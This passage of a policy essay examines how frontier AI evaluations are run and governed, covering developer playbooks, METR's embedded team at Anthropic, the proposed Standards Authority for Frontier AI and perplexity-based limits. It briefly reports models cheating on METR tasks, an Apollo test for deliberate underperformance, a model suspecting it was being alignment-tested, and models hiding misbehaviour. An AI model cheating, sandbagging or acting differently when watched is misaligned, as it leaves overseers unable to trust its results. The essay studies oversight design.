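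People involved in the forum responded to the first post by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, which became the subject of the second post, published on 3 December. The recommendation to ask about recent employment would be easy to adopt, as would a question about donors' holdings.

### What the developers' own guides leave open

Developers have also published advice on outside evaluation, and the most useful is OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026). OpenAI asks evaluators to say whether they are testing what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards hold, or how it compares with other models. It recommends using the strongest credible setup to find out what a model can do at its best, and keeping the scaffold and budget fixed when comparing models.

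The playbook reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute raised a model's budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI says evaluators should describe a score that is still rising in this way as a lower bound. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success. If each attempt costs $20 and 5% of attempts succeed, a success costs $400 on average, which is low enough that it may alarm a reader who found the 5% rate reassuring.

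Evaluators should also check whether the model cheated, refused to answer, had seen the tasks before or deliberately did badly. Human review of one METR test cut GPT-5.4's estimated time horizon from about 13 hours to about 6, because some of its successes involved cheating. Apollo, another outside evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform when a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested.

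Much of this advice goes against OpenAI's short-term interest, since stronger testing makes a model look more dangerous. That is evidence against the suspicion that developers only ever lobby for weaker tests. But the playbook doesn't cover who selects evaluators, who pays them or who controls publication. It recommends that reports include certain details "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", without specifying who decides what those concerns are.

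OpenAI also keeps some influence over the tests themselves. It asks evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding software, which is sensible because customers use Codex and testing with a cruder tool would understate what the model can do. OpenAI also supplied the malicious requests in the British test of GPT-5.5's safeguards. That is harder to defend as a general practice, because an attacker would not be limited to requests the developer had thought of.

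The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, describes its members' practices in an August report. Members usually assess a model's capabilities first and then its safeguards, and outsiders can contribute to both stages. The report recommends outside assessments "where appropriate" and says they may help "in appropriate contexts", which leaves the developer to decide when a model needs one. It says their purpose is to confirm evaluations or claims and to add independence and expertise. An outside assessment can also fail to confirm a claim, as METR's verdict on Anthropic's research report shows, and a developer who expects that outcome has the most reason to decide that an outside assessment isn't appropriate.

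### Evaluators inside the company

METR wrote in its report on Sol that a short test before release could not establish whether a model had merely learned to hide its misbehaviour better. Evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems to establish that. In September, Amodei went some way toward this by pledging to give a team of outsiders ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had started.

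Six METR employees work at Anthropic, using company equipment and workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can require them to redact some sensitive findings. OpenAI plans to let outside groups test models during training.

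More access can improve an evaluation. METR's summary on Mythos 5.2 gave its view as of 23 September, based on remote access and some information from Anthropic, and referred readers to the October assessment for a broader view based on much more internal information. But access alone does not produce evidence that others can check. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted by EconoTimes, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Six people cannot read everything a large company writes, so they depend on employees to tell them where to look. The public also cannot repeat a test that ran on internal systems.

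Gyges (2026) asks in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an auditor with similar ties would probably have to step aside, and that METR has too few staff. Gyges's more fundamental objection is that METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

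Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have legal powers, and a bank that dislikes their findings cannot dismiss them. METR can embarrass Anthropic in public, which gives it some leverage over a company that markets itself on safety, but it cannot stop a release. Anthropic has also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, so dropping outside evaluation altogether would now be awkward. But it could replace METR with an evaluator it liked better and still keep that pledge.

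## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Each developer privately agrees on terms with each outside evaluator, and no evaluator can stop a release. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a single American body that would test every frontier developer's models under common rules and could eventually keep a model off the US market. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to set up such a body themselves, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

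### What Hassabis proposed

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis modelled the proposed authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Funding would "likely mostly come from industry", because the authority would need expensive experts and a lot of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. Hassabis told Axios that independent members would hold a majority, with the rest from industry and government (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*).

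The authority would first choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". Developers would hand over these models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. They would update the tests regularly, perhaps every quarter at first.

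"Up to 30 days" sets a maximum, so a developer that handed over its model two days before launch would still comply. The EU code treats 20 working days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), a Fortune column, describes the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much stronger rule.

Hassabis expected the arrangement to become stricter over time.

| | At first | Later | Condition for the change |
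|---|---|---|---|
| Handing over models | Voluntary | Compulsory for frontier models released in the US | The assessment is "shown to be effective and robust" |
| Writing the tests | The body consults the developers | The body writes its own held-out tests | The body has "eventually" built up the technical capacity |
| Pace of development | Each developer decides | The body can coordinate a slowdown | The situation is serious enough |

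### Who would decide that the tests are ready

Hassabis did not say who would judge whether the body had met these conditions, and the plan depends heavily on that choice, especially for the second row. Consulting developers at the start is sensible, because they know best how to bring out a model's abilities. But a developer that has seen a test can train for it. Suppose a test of safeguards contains 200 malicious requests, and the developers have seen 100 of them. A model trained on those 100 might refuse 98 of them, but only 80 of the 100 it had not seen.

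The developers would gain from keeping the tests they helped write, and they would also supply most of the money the Authority needs to replace those tests. They could delay held-out tests indefinitely, without openly opposing them, by paying for enough staff to run the existing tests but too few to write new ones.

Compulsory review and held-out tests probably need to be introduced together. If review became compulsory first, developers would have to pass a test they had helped write, and the public would take a pass more seriously because the law required the test. If held-out tests came first, a developer that disliked them could stop handing over its models, as OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly did with the UK's AI Security Institute.

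It would be hard to show that the tests were "effective", because if every model passes, the models may be safe or the tests may be too easy. A better trigger would be the gap in the example above. The body could write a small held-out set from the start and retire the shared tests once models did clearly better on them than on the held-out set. With 100 requests in each group, a gap of 18 points is more than four standard errors, so it would be very unlikely to arise by chance. A fixed date would be simpler and harder to dispute, but the body might not be ready by then.

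Someone other than the developers should make this decision. The IASB's predecessor changed from a club into an independent board after the SEC refused to recognise its rules. Hassabis's plan included federal oversight, so a government agency could have played a similar role.

Others wanted firmer terms. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Fortune that he understood the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary scheme, but that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, proposes that a federal regulator set the standards and never lower them. The ban on lowering standards would have blocked several of the changes companies made to their own safety frameworks. But it would be hard to apply to tests that change every quarter, because the regulator would have to decide whether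 each new test was at least as strict as the old one. It could also lock in mistakes, such as the sixfold safety margin that Anthropic later dropped.

### Altman's and Amodei's plans

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published their own plans within about five weeks of Hassabis's. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares the three. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block a model's release. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes. Under his plan, a US-led international forum would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and those that did not comply could lose access to frontier models and markets.

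Amodei's plan has no voluntary stage, so nobody would have to decide when to end one. But the agency would still need developers' help with its first tests, and would have to decide when it could manage without them. It would answer to the president, as nearly all federal agencies now do. Altman's plan would give developers part of the power to punish, because they control who can use their models.

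### How federal backing stalled

Hassabis's proposal won unusual praise from rivals. Altman called it "thoughtful", and Kahn reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who had generally opposed technology regulation, also saw merit in it. On 17 July Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The SEC would oversee the new body because it already has legal authority over such organisations.

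The White House then drafted an executive order, but it did not win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). 李 (*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*) attributes the order's failure to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Gold (2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*) reports that Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against an industry standards body.

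Both men had business reasons to object. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and would lose sales if they slowed down, and Meta's rivals would have a large say in the rules. But Huang also disputes the case for such a body. He says the prediction that AI could destroy humanity "is not grounded on science".

The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved, according to 李. The three companies were already talking when Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September (The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*). OpenAI confirmed the work three days later (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported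 that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight.

Mueller and Yoo hoped that disagreement among companies would keep any one group from controlling a standard. If the Chinese account is right, disagreement had the opposite effect here. Meta and Nvidia helped block the government overseer, which left the three companies that agreed with one another to write the rules.

### What the Authority would do and who might run it

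The Authority would support outside testing before release and set rules for reporting safety incidents. It would turn the promises in companies' safety frameworks into common standards of practice. It would also decide which models need evaluation and what qualifications auditors need, so it could affect the income and access of evaluators such as METR.

The three companies had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some members of the working group thought it had too few resources. CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had replaced its original choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic, according to Kahn.

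The names under discussion for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser show how hard it is to find experts without industry ties. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI until June, about becoming chief executive. Other names included Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state.

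The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject well, but they would be advising a body that sets qualifications for METR's staff and rules for OpenAI. FASB members have to give up posts like these before they start. The companies had not yet contacted everyone on the list, and some may no longer be candidates.

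As of early December 2026, the Authority remains a plan. In September its founders hoped to launch it by the end of the year or in early 2027. Press accounts do not identify who would pay for it, but Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money. Membership rules were undecided. 李 reports that the first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers, though the Authority could include them later if their models passed its thresholds.

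### How FINRA works and which parts are missing

American brokerage firms pay for FINRA, mainly through fees. The law generally requires firms that deal in securities with the public to join, and FINRA can fine or expel those that break its rules. Governors who represent the public must outnumber those from industry. The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions.

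| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Planned Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Brokerage firms | Mostly industry | Not announced |
| Board | Public majority | Independent majority | Not announced |
| Government overseer | SEC | Federal oversight | None |
| Taking part | Compulsory | Voluntary, later compulsory | Undecided |
| Penalties | Fines and expulsion | Later, no release in the US | Not announced |

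The plan therefore copies industry self-regulation, the part of FINRA that critics trust least, but leaves out the government overseer meant to compensate for it. Nobody outside the Authority could reject a weak standard or make a developer hand over a model. The FASB resisted pressure from companies best when the SEC firmly supported it. The Authority would have no such support, although it would also avoid the political pressure that a regulator can pass on, as the SEC did in 2009.

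FINRA's record is mixed even with these powers. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring brokerage firms over small investors. Brad Bennett, who once led its enforcement work, says its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. For example, a firm that paid a $5 million fine every second year instead of spending $10 million a year on compliance would save an average of $7.5 million a year.

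FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" as a warning to investors, but it labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting studied public records of complaints, regulatory action and brokers' ties to expelled firms, and found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. FINRA may have had private information that justified not labelling some of them, and SLCG is not disinterested, because it advises in lawsuits over securities. Even so, the result suggests that an industry-funded body may not use a power it has been given.

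Unlike FINRA, an AI body would also have to keep some of its findings secret because they could help an attacker. Outsiders would then find it hard to tell whether it had been too lenient.

### Would it favour the largest companies?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. According to Axios, certification would also be less of a financial burden for the largest developers, because they already have the lawyers, security staff and government contacts it would require. If a review cost $10 million per model, one review would take 0.1% of yearly revenue at a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 20% at one with $50 million.

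Hassabis's proposal would exempt models below the frontier, including most of those from start-ups and universities. Open-source developers would have seats on the board, and any organisation could earn the "Frontier Lab" designation, which Hassabis thought would bring prestige. The exemption would protect most small developers, but a start-up would lose it just as its model became good enough to compete with the leaders. The proposed body would also set the threshold, so its founders could lower it to catch a rival or raise it to exempt more of their own models.

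Open-source developers have a further reason to worry, because they cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it. This is also the best safety argument for including them. Hassabis told Axios that dangerous capabilities could exist within 18 months in open models that no government could control. The argument suits his company, which competes with those models, but that does not weaken it.

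Critics fear that the tests will be too hard for newcomers and too easy for the companies that wrote them. Both could happen at once, because a review that seldom fails a model may still require costly staff and equipment, which a company that helped design the review would already have.

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had already founded the Frontier Model Forum. A person who had worked with the Forum said that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations in response to public worry rather than to solve a problem. The planned authority would overlap with the Forum, so its founders should be able to say what it could do that the Forum cannot.

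### Keeping industry money out of the standards

In July, former officials and policy researchers Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy proposed a different design in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They compare developers that fund their own evaluators to companies that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their bonds before the 2008 crisis. They have reservations about FINRA's public majority because public governors can acquire conflicts of interest over time, a problem they call "composition drift".

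The plan would separate three jobs and fund them separately. One group, funded only from outside the industry, would define "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering organisation that could serve every evaluator. Others would carry out the evaluations.

The split would let developers contribute money and engineering without paying the people who set the rules. But a company that paid for the testing software could still influence scores without changing the written standard, since FrontierMath scores varied with the scaffold and the computing time. Neutral funding is also scarce, because governments can use a budget to apply pressure and some of the charities interested in AI safety get their money from people who own shares in AI companies.

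The three also point out that developers now grant access separately for each release, under non-disclosure agreements. Even a well-funded, independent standard setter would see only what developers chose to show it unless the law guaranteed access.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Any such body would need a measure of how advanced a model is. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders adopted the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree on a limit to how capable their models could be, and exceed it only after showing that they had adequate safeguards.

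At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. If the *N* tokens that actually follow had probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N,

and perplexity is *e* raised to that number. Suppose a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 50%, 80% and 20%. Its log-perplexity is 0.84 and its perplexity is 2.3, so it is about as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.3 equally likely options. A better model that gives the same tokens 60%, 85% and 25% has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.0.

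OpenAI's models have improved by a little more than this. Their scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). These must be log-perplexities, because perplexity cannot be less than 1. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would stop at an agreed limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's tools for reading a model's written reasoning.

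The measure is a single number that every developer can calculate, and it registers progress from better methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one of several measures. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the limit.

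OpenAI's measure also describes only the base model, before reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A developer that had reached the limit could keep training the same model to write software or find security flaws without changing the model's official score. Retailers could similarly shrink their reported lease debt by moving rent from fixed to variable payments. A developer could also lower its score by training on text similar to the test text, or stay above a limit of 0.70 by stopping at 0.701.

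Pachocki would presumably answer that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and that the limits should use "perplexity and other measurements". Developers could test the first point. If base models with the same score differ widely in dangerous skills after further training, the score misses too much.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have a stake in the choice of measure. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and a common limit would burden its rivals similarly. It also knows how its own models score on the measure it proposed. However, OpenAI gave competitors useful information by publishing the scores, which it could have withheld.

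The way the score is calculated could disadvantage Anthropic. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any fixed limit. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms for the whole passage add up to −104. A model that splits the passage into 130 tokens would score 0.80, while one that splits it into 160 would score 0.65 and seem to already be past the range that worries Pachocki. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference.

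## Applying accounting's safeguards to AI evaluations

The founders of the planned Standards Authority could still copy the safeguards that accounting standard setters use. Most would be weaker when applied to AI, but an AI body could improve on accounting in how it chooses evaluators.

### Board members who have left the industry

FASB members give up their jobs before joining the board. A board that sets AI evaluation standards could require its members to work full time, sell any stake in an AI developer, serve a single term of perhaps five years, and wait a year or two after that term before joining a developer. No member would then vote on a test that their employer's next model has to pass.

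The main cost is lost pay. If a new AI PhD can earn $800,000 a year in industry and the board pays $300,000, a member gives up $2.5 million over five years. Shares in a private company can also be hard to sell quickly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in its proposed rules for auditors. A lead auditor would be barred from holding shares in the company under audit, but others on the team could keep theirs if they disclosed them. People who had recently left a developer could work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions.

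They acknowledge that a lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor who does all the work. A board could have the same problem if its independent members relied on staff on loan from developers, so the employment rules should cover senior staff.

### A levy with very few payers

A law could charge each frontier developer a yearly fee, so that none could withhold money to punish the body for a strict test. ARI's blueprint applies only to developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A fee with the same thresholds would exempt small companies.

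The FASB's levy falls on thousands of listed companies, so no single company's payment matters much. If five developers shared an AI body's $100 million budget equally, one that withheld its payment during a dispute would leave a 20% gap, and the body would need a reserve to cover it.

Evaluators have a similar problem when they depend on fees from the developers they evaluate. ARI proposes passing these fees through a fund run by the regulator and capping the share of an evaluator's income that can come from any one developer. Brundage and colleagues report that other fields usually set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. Under a 15% cap, an evaluator with five developers as clients could get at most 75% of its income from them and would have to find the rest elsewhere. A higher cap would be easier to meet but would let evaluators depend more on each developer.

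A voluntary fund could start sooner. A plan in Tech Policy Press would have an independent non-profit run the fund, partly to ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling money. But developers could stop paying, as the FASB's donors could before 2002. The plan that Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations would make this harder by putting several years of funding and access to models in the same agreement, so a developer could not quietly withdraw either one.

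### Who assigns the evaluator

Accounting is a poor guide to choosing evaluators, because companies still choose and pay their own auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an evaluator to each audit.

ARI would have government examiners do all the evaluations at first. If enough good private evaluators emerged, each developer would eventually have two for every type of risk, one it chose and one the government assigned. If their findings differed markedly, for example because they used different numbers of tries, that would trigger a review.

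Evaluators who are assigned to a developer don't have to fear losing its next invitation. But assignment takes time, because each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems. It also requires a reasonably large pool of evaluators. If only three organisations can test for biological risks, a developer can get to know all three, and each may hope to sell it other services.

### Drafts and votes

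The body could publish a draft of each test's method, covering the threat, the kinds of task, the number of tries and the threshold, while keeping the tasks themselves secret. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) has already tried something close to this. It released draft guidance on benchmark evaluations and took comments for 60 days, until 31 March, which is half the usual period for an IASB draft.

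Even a 60-day comment period may be too long when a new model shows an unexpected skill. The body could tighten a test immediately and take comments afterwards, but always take them before loosening one. This rule would have prevented a change like the IASB's in October 2008, which loosened a standard without prior comment. The drawback is that an unfair new test could hold up a harmless model for two months.

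Voting rules could also make it harder to loosen a standard than to tighten it. A board of seven might require four votes to adopt a stricter test and five to adopt an easier one. To compare two tests' strictness, the board could run both on the same ten earlier models. If the old test flagged four of them as dangerous and the new one flagged three, the change would need five votes. ARI's ban on lowering standards would still let technical requirements relax as safety research advances, as long as the public's safety margin never shrinks.

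Such rules can preserve a bad test. They can also fail if developers influence which earlier models the board uses for the comparison.

### Legal backing and later review

The most important safeguard in accounting was a regulator willing to defend the standard setter. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes that AI developers register their most advanced models with the government and confidentially disclose how they built and tested them. Businesses that bought access to an unregistered model would face penalties, and the government could halt a model's use by suspending its registration.

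Hadfield's registry would not require a model to pass any test, but a law could add that condition, and the agency would then enforce the body's tests without writing them. Penalties on buyers would not apply to a model that its developer used only internally, so the law would have to cover internal use separately, as ARI's blueprint does.

Tests also need review after they take effect. Reviewers who did not write a test could check whether outsiders later got a model to do much more than it had done in the test. Under ARI's proposal, the whole scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and Congress's audit office would review it first. That would let Congress drop a scheme that had failed, but opponents could also end a working scheme just by blocking the renewal vote. Individual tests could be reviewed every six months, with the old test staying in force until its replacement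 was ready. If the old test lapsed first, developers would gain by delaying the replacement.

### A threshold test for biological-weapons assistance

Suppose the body wants to know whether a model would substantially help someone with basic training make a biological weapon. It decides that a model needs stronger safeguards if it can complete half of a set of hidden tasks.

| Step | Who decides | What developers see | What the public sees |
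|---|---|---|---|
| Threat, method and threshold | The board, after public comment | Everything except hazardous details | The same |
| Tasks | Biologists and security experts with clearance | A few sample tasks | How many there are, and their general subjects |
| Testing | An assigned evaluator | Neither the hidden tasks nor the answers | The rules on tries, time and tools |
| Result | The evaluator, with a check by the body's staff | The score, by subject | A rating and the reasons for it |
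| Objection | An arbitrator with clearance | The ruling in full | The ruling without hazardous details |

Anyone, including developers, who know how people misuse their models, could use the comment period to suggest threats and kinds of task for the tests to cover. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would let a small group with security clearance use intelligence reports to improve the tests, without letting the government write them. The board would vote on the method and threshold before anyone ran the test on a new model, and members who disagreed would publish their reasons.

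All seven members would need clearance, because otherwise some would vote on tasks they had never read. The requirement would shrink the pool of candidates further and give the government a way to remove a member by revoking their clearance.

Suppose a model completes 76 of 160 hidden tasks, or 47.5%. The 95% margin of error is about eight points either way, so the model's true rate could easily be above 50%. The board could therefore require the whole range to lie below the 50% threshold. A model would then avoid the stronger safeguards only if it completed 67 tasks or fewer, about 42%. With 640 tasks the limit would rise to about 46%, so developers would have a reason to support a larger test. The margin covers only chance in the selection of tasks, so a score could still be too low because the evaluator made too little effort.

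Graders make mistakes, so the developer must have a way to object. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors and respond to preliminary conclusions, keep those responses on record, and send unresolved disputes to arbitration. In this example, the developer could send one employee with clearance to read 20 randomly chosen graded answers in a secure room. The body would then retire those 20 tasks.

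If the employee found a grading error, the arbitrator would have the graders recheck all 160 answers, because correcting only the errors a developer reports would skew the score. The stronger safeguards would stay in place during the dispute so that a developer couldn't gain time by objecting to everything.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would divide the findings into three tiers: ratings for the public, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details about dangerous capabilities. They want to define the tiers from the first day because secrecy tends to spread when it has no set limits. Brundage and colleagues would let regulators see the full report in some cases and have the auditor confirm that the public summary is fair, though the public would still have to trust the auditor about the unpublished parts.

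Hidden tasks can leak during the test because they have to be given to the model. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on them, and suggest adding marker text that would later show whether a model had been trained on the test. A sealed computing environment that neither side could look into would be safer. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

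Government can run hidden tests on easier subjects. In July, NIST (2026) launched a programme that tests models on unseen data in an isolated environment. But developers volunteer for it, and its first three tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026).

### Where AI weakens the safeguards

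| How AI differs from accounting | Safeguards it weakens most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A handful of measured companies | Levy, later review | Each pays a large share, and a few results rarely show a pattern |
| Experts concentrated in those companies | Severed employment, outside appointment | Strict rules exclude many of the people who understand the tests |
| Tests outdated within months | Public drafts, voting rules | A slow process leaves an old test in force |
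| Secrecy for security reasons | Public drafts and reasons, later review | Outsiders cannot check tasks they cannot see |
| No organised users like investors | Public drafts, regulator backing | The regulator hears mostly from developers |

The lack of organised users may be the hardest problem to fix. Large investors helped win the second fight over stock options, and they had money at stake in the companies whose accounts they read. Businesses that buy AI models care whether a model is reliable, but they have little more reason than anyone else to study its biological-weapons score. Almost nobody will spend months on a comment letter about a danger everyone shares, as Olson's reasoning predicts.

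Many American states pay a consumer advocate to argue against electricity companies that ask to raise prices. An AI standards body could pay a small technical team to oppose developers' requests for easier tests. The team would at least read every draft, although it would have to compete with developers for scarce experts, and whoever controlled its budget could weaken it.

### What crash tests can and cannot teach

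Car buyers care about crash-test ratings. Euro NCAP, which has the support of European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, has published them for new cars since 1997. Carmakers at first protested that the tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Carmakers have no legal duty to take part, but most cooperate because good ratings help sell cars.

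Euro NCAP can buy a car without asking the manufacturer, much as METR can test a model once it is on sale. But an AI developer, unlike a carmaker, can change its product at any time, even after customers have started using it, without telling them.

Crash tests can be public because a car that does well in a staged crash usually does better in a similar real one. But manufacturers do design for the test. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, tested how well seven small SUVs protected the front passenger. All seven had earned good ratings for protecting the driver in the same kind of crash, but only one protected the passenger equally well. Similarly, a model trained on a published test can do well on that test but worse on similar tasks the test doesn't cover.

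Euro NCAP has revised its tests many times and warns buyers not to compare ratings from different periods. AI evaluators could easily copy this by putting a version number on every score. A voluntary rating could also work for qualities that customers want, such as not leaking their data. It would do much less to reduce the risk from biological weapons, because a customer gains almost nothing from choosing the model that is less useful to an attacker.

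### Rival institutional designs

Gadinis wants an AI board modelled on accounting to write the standard that frontier developers must meet, and a corps of auditors to verify that they meet it. Gadinis takes as a model the IASB's rules, under which members cut their ties to industry and a monitoring board can only veto appointments. Gadinis prefers this arrangement to a federal agency, which would answer to the president.

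The design gives politicians fewer ways to interfere, but they still have some. The agencies on a monitoring board could answer to the president too, and the European Commission forced the IASB to act in 2008 without controlling any of its appointments. Gadinis's board would also need a government to insist on its independence, as the SEC did with the IASB.

In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue that fixed standards can do harm because inconsistent ones multiply and soon go out of date. In less than a year, ChatGPT gained two new underlying models and the ability to read and create images, so an audit standard written for the first version would soon have missed most of what mattered. They propose a standing board that would keep revising audit methods, represent the people AI affects, and examine how a company develops its models as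 well as the finished product.

Somebody has to keep updating the tests, but frequent revision gives developers more chances to lobby, and each small change attracts less attention than a major new standard. A standing board would therefore need the rules on drafts and votes more than a slow one would.

Brundage and colleagues concentrate on the auditors. They propose an oversight body, modelled on the PCAOB, that would set standards for auditors, subject to government approval. It could withdraw accreditation from auditors who did poor work, and have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. These powers directly address the danger that evaluators become lenient to keep their clients. Several of the many contributors work for organisations, including Apollo and METR, that could sell or carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the plan, though they also propose rules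 that would restrict their own employers.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that elected governments decide what outcomes they want and license private regulators, which have more technical skill, to work out how to achieve them. Developers would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better methods. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be a customer in this market.

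The plan suits harms that happen often. If banks using one private regulator suffer 200 frauds per million payments and banks using another suffer 300, the government can tell which regulator is doing better. But suppose one AI regulator's clients have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and another's have a 1 in 10,000 chance. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99.0% for the first and 99.9% for the second, so the government would learn almost nothing from such a decade about which regulator is better. Developers could meanwhile choose the more lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that regulatory markets will not work in all circumstances.

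Legislators have already taken up related ideas. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July that would require the largest developers to hire licensed private verifiers. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers. Their approval would help a company in court but not fully protect it. A California bill that offered stronger protection failed this year.

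The essay objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers under these laws. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that overlooked a danger would have to pay for the damage, so it would have a strong reason to test carefully. American car insurers fund crash tests partly for this reason.

Insurance works less well for the largest disasters. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, an expected loss of $100 million a year. Society would gain far more than $20 million from a $20 million safeguard that removed the risk. But if the policy pays out at most $5 billion, the insurer expects to pay only $5 million a year, so it has little reason to insist on the safeguard. A government could require more cover, but few insurers could pay for a disaster of that size.

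For tests of catastrophic risk, the strongest combination is probably Manheim and colleagues' standing board, Gadinis's employment rules, and an outside body that assigns evaluators and checks their work. Insurance and regulatory markets could handle more common harms, where losses appear soon enough to hurt a careless insurer or regulator.

### Government as the party that captures the test

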